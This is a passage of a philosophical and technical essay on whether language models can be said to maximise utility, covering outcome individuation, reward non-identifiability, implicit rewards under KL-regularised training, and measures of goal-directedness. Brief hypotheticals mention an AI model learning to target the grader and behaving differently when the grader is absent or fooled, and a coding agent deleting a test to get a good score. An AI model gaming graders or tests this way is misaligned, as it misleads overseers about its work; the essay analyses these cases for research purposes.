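To exclude such cases, Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him. But when the only options are home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. If it really would be cowardly, staying at home is worse in that case than when the alternative is Rome, so Broome lets Maurice count it as a separate outcome, whereas Herb has no such justification for counting his outcomes separately.

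Filipović objects that it is often unclear what counts as a justification. Suppose that if Maurice turned down a trip to the mountains, he would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether that feeling makes the outcome different, we must first know whether it is rational for him to care about it. Broome's limit therefore requires a theory of what is worth caring about, which decision theory was meant to do without.

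James Dreier looked for a test that relies only on the agent's own preferences. If Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because turning down the mountains would make him a coward, but he can imagine it. If he would still choose the mountains, his preferences are intransitive. Filipović replies that Herb could pass the test by having equally odd preferences about imaginary choices. Mamou adds that some people who deserve to pass the test could fail it. Someone might make the same three choices because she loves skiing and Rome makes her homesick, and she has no reason to prefer an evening at home to the mountains, even in imagination.

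These objections count against Dreier's test as a standard of rationality. They matter less for judging whether a utility function is informative, because an answer about an imaginary choice is new evidence that could have been different. A researcher can put such choices to a language model as easily as real ones, though the model may only be predicting what a person would say.

Another approach requires the description to be complete from the start. Mamou argues that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and that identifying this description requires a separate theory. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) similarly defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. However, researchers usually fit a utility function to a language model to find out what the model cares about.

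In practice, researchers make this decision by convention. Suppose a model always picks whichever drink the prompt lists first. If the outcomes are tea and coffee, its choices contradict each other when the order changes. If they are "tea, listed first", "tea, listed second" and so on, it consistently prefers the drink listed first. Researchers who treat the order as irrelevant are judging that no sensible preference would depend on it. That judgement is reasonable, but it is the kind Broome had in mind, and researchers could not have inferred it from the model's choices.

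### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Even if we fix the states and actions in advance, many reward functions will fit the same behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In an early paper on the method, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the agent acts optimally and found that there is typically a large set of reward functions for which the same policy is optimal. This set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb excludes the zero function, but it chooses among rewards that all fit the behaviour.

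If the agent is optimal, observing it in different environments also helps. A driver who turns left at a junction may like turning left or may live on the left. We can find out which by watching her at a junction where her home is on the right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a similar result for agents that choose better actions with higher probability but not with certainty. We can recover such an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment if it discounts the future at two different rates.

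This no longer works if the agent may be irrational in ways we don't know. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly knows only that $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function satisfies this equation for some planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. More observation cannot help, since the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

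A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and consider three absurd explanations:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and produces $\pi$.
- The reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
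- The reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second explanation uses the same function as the twitching robot. All three explanations take only a few lines of code beyond a description of $\pi$. No correct explanation can be much shorter than that description, because we can recover $\pi$ by running the planner on the reward. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.

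Preferring simpler explanations also does not distinguish a reward function from its negative. For any planner $p$, define a planner $-p$ that reverses the sign of the reward and then does what $p$ would do. If $p$ and $R$ produce a policy, so do $-p$ and $-R$, and the program for the second pair is longer only by a couple of minus signs. Suppose a language model recommends the cheaper of two flights nine times in ten. We could attribute to it the goal of saving the user money, with occasional mistakes, or the goal of making the user overpay, with frequent mistakes. We could not rule out the second account from the model's recommendations alone, however many we recorded.

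Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, more tentatively, that an explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest. But the problem of opposite signs arises in any language that can express a minus sign in a few symbols.

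They conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires normative assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as nearly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives. The result applies to an observer who sees only the policy, but researchers can also look inside a language model. If a model computes a score for each option and its choice changes when researchers alter the score, as Gilg and colleagues found with pairs of tasks, they can reject the planner that ignores every reward. They still have to assume that systems tend to choose what they value in order to say whether the score measures how much the model likes an option or how much it dislikes it, but this assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality.

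### Why fixed outcomes make the claim informative

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection between utility and goals. We can model anything as an expected utility maximiser, but doing so is a good idea only for some systems. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot just as well as a program that models the whole world and picks the action that best serves a utility function, and it is far shorter. But a person can predict a chess program's moves much more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by working through its code by hand. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed when modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. Researchers have since proposed numerical measures of goal-directedness based on similar ideas.

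Shah replied that this may describe the observer more than the system. Some of Shah's relatives find it easiest to think of their laptops as pursuing goals, but that is no reason to fear that laptops will take over. Fernandez's second version partly avoids this problem. It counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts the system works by maximising expected utility. This does not depend on what the observer knows, but no general method can find the shortest program, so in practice we compare the models we have thought of. Opposite reward functions remain a problem if we want to know what a system really values, but not if we only want to predict it, because both accounts imply the same choices.

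A utility function can help with prediction only if each outcome keeps the same utility from one choice to the next. Ten drinks make 45 pairs, so there are $2^{45}$ ways, or about 35 trillion, to choose one drink from each pair. Only $10!$ of these, about 3.6 million, follow a ranking of the drinks, so a model that picked at random would have about a one in ten million chance of fitting a utility function. If we count "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is water" as different outcomes, and do the same for every other drink, each of the 35 trillion patterns fits some utility function.

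The triviality objection is therefore correct that any behaviour maximises some utility function when outcomes are unrestricted, but this does not make every attribution empty. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gave each outcome a single number for all its comparisons. Its utility functions could therefore have mispredicted the held-out choices, but they rarely did.

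## Is choosing the next token already a form of utility maximisation?

Choosing the next token can be described exactly as utility maximisation in two ways, but neither is enough to show that a model has preferences, because both also apply to a model with random parameters that produces only gibberish. First, sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise to the logits and picking the token with the highest total, so the logits act as utilities. Second, any policy that gives every token some probability strikes the best possible balance, for some reward function, between earning reward and staying close to another policy.

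### Sampling as noisy maximisation

Suppose the software that runs a model draws an independent random number for each possible next token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which a number falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$, each token has exactly the same probability of being picked as under softmax sampling at that temperature. *FlashSampling* (2026) traces this result to work by Gumbel in 1954, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) includes a proof.

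At a temperature of 1, the total for token $i$ is its logit $u_i$ plus its noise, and this falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{u_i}e^{-x})$. The token wins with a total of $x$ if every other total is lower. Multiplying the density of its own total at $x$ by the probability that each of the others is lower gives $e^{u_i}e^{-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})$, where $S=\sum_j e^{u_j}$. We then integrate over all values of $x$:

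$$P(i)=e^{u_i}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})\,dx=\frac{e^{u_i}}{S}$$

This is the softmax formula. At other temperatures, we can divide every total by $\tau$ without changing which is highest, so the logits are divided by $\tau$ as usual. In the earlier example, where tea had a logit of 2 and coffee a logit of 0, coffee has the higher total only if its noise exceeds tea's by more than 2, which happens about 12 per cent of the time.

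Economists call this a random utility model. They usually have to infer the utilities from people's choices, after assuming a distribution for the noise. Buchanan and Foster point out that researchers can read the logits of an open model directly, and that the noise comes only from the sampling.

Software can literally choose the next token by taking a maximum. *FlashSampling* presents a sampler that never calculates the softmax probabilities. It adds noise to each token's logit in turn and keeps the largest total so far. Other software could run the same model by calculating the probabilities and drawing from them, and users couldn't tell the difference from the output. So whether a model has preferences can't depend on whether the software takes a maximum.

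Within a single prompt, the ranking of tokens by logit is complete and transitive whatever the model's parameters, because any set of numbers has a complete and transitive order. But comparing tea with coffee, coffee with water and water with tea takes three prompts, and the model computes new logits for each. It could favour tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. Softmax does not prevent such a cycle, so Buchanan and Foster say that the axioms they test are not "mechanical consequences of the architecture".

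### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The other result comes from how developers train models on human preferences. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may end up giving a single high-scoring answer.

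The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$ to a prompt. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If the reference gives each of two answers a probability of 1/2 and the policy gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is about 0.33. It would be 0.69 if the policy always gave the first answer.

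Training then aims to maximise $J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, the best policy with $\beta = 0.5$ gives the first answer 88 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

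To see why the formula is correct, take its logarithm and rearrange it to get $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ gives an identity that Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states for every policy:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser.

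We can also use the formula in reverse. Given any policy $\pi$ and reference $\rho$ that both give every answer some probability, we can define the reward as $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$. Then $\rho(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $\pi(y)$, $Z$ equals 1, and the best policy for this reward is the one we started with. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) states this inversion and notes that we can add any constant that depends only on the prompt to the reward. Like the function that gives the twitching robot 1 for every twitch, this implicit reward is built from the behaviour, although it comes in degrees and works for policies that act at random.

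Such a policy also does not maximise expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Suppose two answers have the same reward and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2. Then $J$ is higher by $\beta\log 2$ for a coin toss between the answers than for either answer alone. An expected utility maximiser would be indifferent, because a lottery between two equally good prizes is worth as much as either prize. The KL penalty is a preference about the policy's own probabilities, and it violates the Independence axiom.

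### Implicit rewards in practice

The inversion is also the basis of a popular training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Developers often assume that a person comparing two answers will prefer the first with probability $e^{r(y_1)}/(e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)})$. Rafailov and colleagues replaced $r$ with the implicit reward, which removed the need to fit a separate reward model. The unknown $\beta\log Z$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and developers can train the policy directly to predict people's choices. With $\beta$ at 0.5, for instance, a policy that predicts that 90 per cent of people will prefer one answer has odds of producing that answer rather than the other that are 81 times those under the reference.

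The implicit reward in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (DPO) is informative because people's comparisons determine it, which makes it an estimate of what those people prefer. Without such comparisons, the formula still assigns a reward function to the policy, but it only restates the policy's probabilities.

A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the idea to single tokens. They used the Q-function from reinforcement learning, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect, less penalties, from adding token $a$ to text $s$ and then continuing in the best way. If $V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, the best policy gives each token the probability $e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$. This is the softmax formula with $Q$ in place of the logits and $\beta$ in place of the temperature. For any logits, we can therefore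 set $Q$ equal to them and work out the reward for each token:

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\log\rho(a\,|\,s)-V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the text after the token is added, and $V(s')$ is zero once the answer is complete. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model's logits are always the optimal Q-function for some reward, though that reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved".

### How little the implicit reward fixes

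The implicit reward depends on a reference that we are free to choose. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Reference | Reward for answer 1 | Reward for answer 2 | Reward for answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the uniform reference, the model seems to value the first answer most. With the second, the order seems reversed, and with the third, the model seems indifferent. We can obtain any rewards $r$ by setting the reference proportional to $\pi(y)e^{-r(y)/\beta}$. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) proves that the same is true of sequences of decisions, where one policy can be optimal under different references, rewards and even rules for how the environment responds.

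The most natural reference is the model before its last stage of training. But the implicit reward then measures how training changed each answer's probability, which can differ greatly from how likely the answer is now. In the second row of the table, the third answer has the highest reward because its probability doubled, though the model gives it only a fifth of the time.

A language model's implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the model does not generate correct answers itself. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained a small model on pairs of routes through a graph, in which only one route visited every point once and returned to its start. On new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3 per cent of the time, but the model did not generate any correct routes. The implicit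 reward depends on how much training raised an answer's probability, so an answer whose probability rose from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a high implicit reward, but the model will almost never generate it.

Even with a fixed reference, we can change when rewards arrive without changing which policy is best. Suppose one reward function gives a model 10 for finishing a report and nothing before that. Another gives it 6 as soon as it has written an outline and takes the 6 back when the text ends, so finishing then adds 4 and giving up after the outline subtracts 6. Each outcome has the same total reward under both functions, so the same policy is best for both. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it values the outline for its own sake.

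This is called reward shaping. In general, we choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for final states, and add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. (If later rewards count for less, we first multiply $\Phi(s')$ by the discount rate.) We can shift logits in the same way. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text changes no probabilities, but in the formula above it lowers the reward for the token just before that point by 5 and raises the reward for the token just after by 5.

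*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats such ambiguity as harmless when all the compatible reward functions give the same answer to the question being asked. By this standard, shaping is harmless for predicting behaviour, because shaped rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment. Uncertainty about the reference matters more. Suppose the developers of the policy in the table weakened the penalty by halving $\beta$ while keeping the rewards fixed. The probability of the first answer would rise from 0.5 to about 0.66 if the reference is uniform, but fall to about 0.37 with the second reference.

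### Tokens and what they mean

Different tokens often mean the same thing. Suppose someone asks a model for a favour and it begins its reply with "No" with probability 0.4, "Yes" with probability 0.3 and "Sure" with probability 0.3. If logits are utilities, the model would rather refuse, because "No" has the highest logit, but it agrees 60 per cent of the time. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so the most probable string may not express the most probable answer.

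The temperature then affects which outcome the model seems to prefer, even though its logits stay the same. At a temperature of 0.25 this model refuses about 61 per cent of the time, and near zero it always refuses.

A first token is also a poor guide to the answer that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models heavily misrepresented the answers the models wrote out, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal was likely. In mathematics, the first token may hardly affect the outcome. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced a model to begin its solutions to school problems with tokens it ranked from 1st to 20th. The top token had an average probability of 0.653 and led to a correct answer 87.69 per cent of the time. The 20th had an average probability of 0.000013 and still led to a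 correct answer 85.41 per cent of the time. The model reached nearly the same outcomes from both tokens, even though the gap in their probabilities would suggest an overwhelming preference for the top one.

Mu and colleagues work out when a policy that is optimal over outputs is also optimal over meaningful actions. They count all outputs that make the surrounding software do the same thing, such as click a particular button, as one action. The KL divergence between two policies over outputs is the divergence over actions plus the average divergence over wordings given the action. If every wording of an action has the same reward and consequences, departing from the reference policy's mix of wordings can only increase the KL penalty. The best policy therefore keeps that mix, and the problem reduces to a choice between actions.

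With a uniform reference and $\beta$ at 1, the model that receives the request meets this condition. "No" has an implicit reward of 0.18, while "Yes" and "Sure" both have −0.11. Agreeing in either wording has a probability of 2/3 under the reference and 0.6 under the policy, so its reward is also −0.11. Refusing therefore has the higher reward, and the model agrees more often than it refuses only because the reference includes two ways to agree and one to refuse. If the model said "Yes" half the time and "Sure" a tenth of the time, their rewards would be 0.41 and −1.20, so the reward for agreeing would depend on the wording.

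The condition fails if the grader rewards brevity or a particular format. It may also fail because of how training works. Razin and colleagues show that raising the implicit reward of one answer can lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase or leave it unchanged. In their experiments, implicit rewards ranked paraphrased and translated answers less accurately than a conventional reward model did, but were as accurate or more so when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

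Optimising each token separately can also give a different result from optimising whole answers. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B, and the reference picks each half the time. B always earns a reward of 1, while after A the reference is equally likely to earn 2 or 0. Both openings earn 1 on average, so a method that compares those averages leaves the first choice at 50 per cent. But with $\beta$ at 1, the best policy over whole answers begins with A about 61 per cent of the time, because it can then make the continuation that earns 2 more likely. Zhang shows that the product of such token-by-token improvements equals the optimum over whole answers only in a special case. Replacing the averages with the optimal Q-function solves the problem, because that function accounts for later improvements.

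### What would give the claim content

We can test whether a policy is optimal if we fix the reward, the reference and $\beta$ without looking at the policy. Mu and colleagues did this with a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, that performed tasks on web pages. The reward was success at the task and the reference was the model before training. The tasks were simple enough that they could calculate the optimal policy exactly and measure how far the trained model's preferences between actions were from it. By the end of training this error had fallen by 69 to 90 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and control software around the model. It fell just as much on tasks the model had not trained on. Unlike the inversion, this test could have failed, so the result supports describing the trained model, under those conditions, as close to optimal for task success with a KL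 penalty.

An independent measure of success can also show that a log-ratio is not a measure of value. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that scores each token by how much a helpful hint raises the model's log-probability for it. These scores weigh every small shift of probability between tokens as the tokens' true values do only if they equal those values times a positive number, plus a constant. Ranking the tokens correctly isn't enough. If three tokens have values of 0, 1 and 2, scores of 0, 1 and 4 put them in the right order but exaggerate the advantage of the best one.

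On competition mathematics, one version of the token scores, which compared a helpful hint with a misleading one, ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 50.5 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Training with the token scores left accuracy at 24 to 34 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for training on correctness alone. On a biology task where the hint was the right answer, the scores ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 81 to 92 per cent of the time, and training with them helped.

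Logits would also be informative if they were stable across prompts. Buchanan and Foster assume that an option's logit equals a fixed multiple of its value plus a constant for that prompt. Under this assumption, a model whose logits favour tea over coffee by 2 and coffee over water by 1 must favour tea over water by 3. At a temperature of 1, it will then pick tea over water about 95 per cent of the time. A model can easily fail this test, and in their experiments the models' preference orderings were more consistent than the strengths of those preferences.

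### Being trained on a reward and pursuing it

A policy can be close to optimal for the reward its developers used without the model representing that reward or aiming at it, because the model need never receive the reward as an input. Kim and No describe how training uses the reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for teaching models to reason. The software samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how much the software raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in that attempt. If four of eight attempts are correct, every token in a correct attempt gets a weight of +1 and every token in an incorrect one gets −1.

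An opening word such as "First" therefore receives as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Kim and No found that the probability of the most common opening rose steadily during training, though the choice of opening barely affected success. Training reinforced the opening because it appeared in correct answers.

The same process also makes correct answers more common, but it can do so in many ways. A model might get better at arithmetic, develop a habit of checking its work, or learn to represent what the grader rewards and try to produce it. Changes that produce the same answers during training earn the same reward, but they could lead to very different behaviour when the grader is absent or easy to fool.

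A model can have an implicit reward even if nobody trained it on a reward. DPO aims at the same optimal policy as training with a reward model, but without fitting one. Training a model to copy example answers also produces an implicit reward. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this training is mathematically a special case of inferring a reward from behaviour, and that the resulting model's log-probabilities are a shaped version of that reward. Li, Vu and colleagues recovered token rewards from models trained this way and used them to improve the models further, so the rewards contain useful information about the examples. But a model that has only learned to copy an expert's answers may have no aim that those answers serve.

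Mu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained a model on web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in its description of the page. The contents, the available actions and the rewards stayed the same, so the optimal decisions did too. The model's most probable action changed in about half of the situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 per cent, but showing the menu of actions as a list left success at 86.0 per cent. If the model was pursuing success at the task, it could do so only when the page looked familiar. We can't tell from the experiment whether it lacked the goal or misread the reversed description, and a larger model might do better.

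Some models may nevertheless represent something like expected reward. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that they might contain neurons that predict whether the current line of reasoning will end in a correct answer, because in an idealised setting the optimal policy and the value of each step are mathematically linked. The paper offers this link as motivation rather than proof. Even if such neurons exist, a model could predict success without seeking it. A researcher could look for the difference by altering the neurons' activity and checking whether the model abandons a line of reasoning when the predicted chance of success falls.

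## What would make the attribution informative?

Since every policy maximises some utility function, an attribution is informative only if it makes a further claim that could be false. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards for what that claim should be. This section compares them using a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room falls below 20 °C, a chess program, and a language model. Most people would say that the chess program tries to win, and few would ask what the thermostat wants, but people disagree about the language model.

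### Prediction and compression

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting a system. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and work out what its beliefs and desires would lead it to do. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads Dennett as holding, roughly, that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is goal-directed, only facts about how well a model of it as a rational agent fits.

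Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a Bayesian comparison. A device, in their sense, is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a utility function together with a procedure that usually picks the best action for it. If both kinds of explanation start out equally probable, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

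where $M_g$ is the average probability that the goal-based explanations give to the observed actions, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices. Each average can give more weight to explanations with shorter descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices reacted to the cell in front and the last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the goal-based explanations made its path about 940 times as probable as the devices did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the devices made its path more than 100 million times as probable as the goal-based explanations did. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The goal-based explanations made this path more probable than the devices did only if they allowed for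 a change of goal. A language model's apparent goals change with its prompt, so a verdict about it could also depend on whether a change of goal is allowed.

Dennett's borderline case was the thermostat. The mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as short as the goal, "keep the room near the setting", so neither has much advantage. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would list a huge number of parameters, but the goal of winning can be stated in a few words. This advantage is limited if we ignore computing time, because a device's description can include a general procedure for finding the best action, which adds only a fixed length. A language model also has a very long mechanical description, but it is harder to find a short goal that predicts what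 it writes. For example, "it wants to be helpful" doesn't predict which of many possible helpful answers it will give.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal-based prediction with random choice instead. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision with $n$ possible actions, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s)-\log\tfrac{1}{n}\right],\qquad \pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s]}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s]}}$$

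The hypothetical policy $\pi_\beta$ is a softmax with expected utilities in place of logits. It is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so by using it we assume only that the system achieves that expected utility. $\beta$ sets how reliably $\pi_\beta$ picks better actions, and we choose the $\beta$ for which $\pi_\beta$ best predicts the real policy $\pi$.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best $\beta$ is $\log 2$, because $\pi_\beta$ then also chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time. The predictions of $\pi_\beta$ have an average log-probability of $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2=-0.50$, against −0.69 for random guesses, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

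A thermostat that always switches correctly also scores 0.69 per decision. A chess program with 30 legal moves can score at most $\log 30$, or 3.4, on one move. Scores add up over decisions, so five correct thermostat decisions outscore any such move. MEG therefore measures how strongly the behaviour is evidence against random choice, which has little to do with how sophisticated the system is. It also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give worse-than-random behaviour a negative score.

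For a language model, the result depends mostly on which outcomes we consider. If they include the text itself, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a model on its own output would not be very insightful. We need outcomes beyond the text, such as whether the user's program runs. If the model steers towards something we didn't think to include, its score will be misleadingly low. The goal also has to be hard to achieve by accident. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal region in a small grid, and the best policy's score fell as they enlarged the region, because more policies would have succeeded.

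### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues against definitions that consider only what a system actually does, including that of Orseau and colleagues, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

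In their example, a mouse on ice reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that tries to go right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.30, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.70. A mouse that is after the cheese, and has had time to learn about the new ice, will switch to the left, while one that just has a habit of going right will keep trying to go right.

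The same method can separate ends from means. The mouse responds to the ice because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If we give the mouse the cheese wherever it stands, and it stops adjusting to the ice, it didn't value the position for its own sake. Observation alone may not reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when every connection between a system's decisions and an outcome runs through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome.

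A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, where the training process usually adapts and the finished policy does not. Two chess programs that play ordinary chess equally well could differ on the test. If knights started to move like bishops, a program that searches ahead using the current rules would find new moves, but a fixed network trained on ordinary chess would keep choosing moves that suited the old rules.

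A language model's parameters are also fixed after training, but its prompt can describe the change. If told that the "delete" command now saves the file, the model may adapt at once, so it could pass a test that a fixed chess network fails. If it doesn't adapt, we still need to check whether it understood the change, since the definition applies only to changes the system knows about.

### A state that represents value

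In a comment on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo compares utility to the health points of video game characters. A doctor might be able to use such a number to decide whom to treat first, but an engineer who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would understand livers less well. Ngo objects that a purely behavioural definition of utility maximisation fits any agent, and that nobody had explained which internal features would make a real system a maximiser.

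The attribution might be informative if the system has a state that encodes how good its options are, and altering that state changes its choices. Chess programs often have such a state because they calculate a score for each position, for example by counting nine points for a queen. If a programmer sets the queen's value to zero, the program will start giving its queen away. A thermostat's dial comes close, since it encodes a target temperature and turning it changes when the heater runs. But the dial affects only one switch, and we can describe everything it does without mentioning value.

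Nobody writes such a score into a language model, so researchers have to look for one. The direction that Gilg and colleagues used to steer models' choices between tasks is a good candidate. To count as such a score, a candidate should influence different kinds of choice in the way its supposed content implies. An effect on one kind isn't enough, because raising the logit of the letter "A" would also change the answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire, and nobody would call that logit a value.

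### Assigning beliefs and desires together

David Lewis and other interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test. It may want the program to work and believe that the test is obsolete, or it may want a good score and believe that the program would fail the test. We can choose between these explanations only by looking at what else the agent does, such as whether it tells the user about the deletion or keeps obsolete tests that the program passes.

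Attributing beliefs and desires to a thermostat adds nothing to its switching rule. We could say it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but that belief and desire never combine with any others. In a chess program, the same desire to win combines with different beliefs in thousands of positions, and attributing it helps us predict a move in each.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they are much less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. One objection is that a language model can only produce text. They reply that some models control robots, and that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs and desires. They find some positive evidence in bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get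 nothing if the responder refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder, which might mean it was taking the other player's position into account. Coding agents provide better evidence, since they divide a task into parts, test their work and change the plan when it fails.

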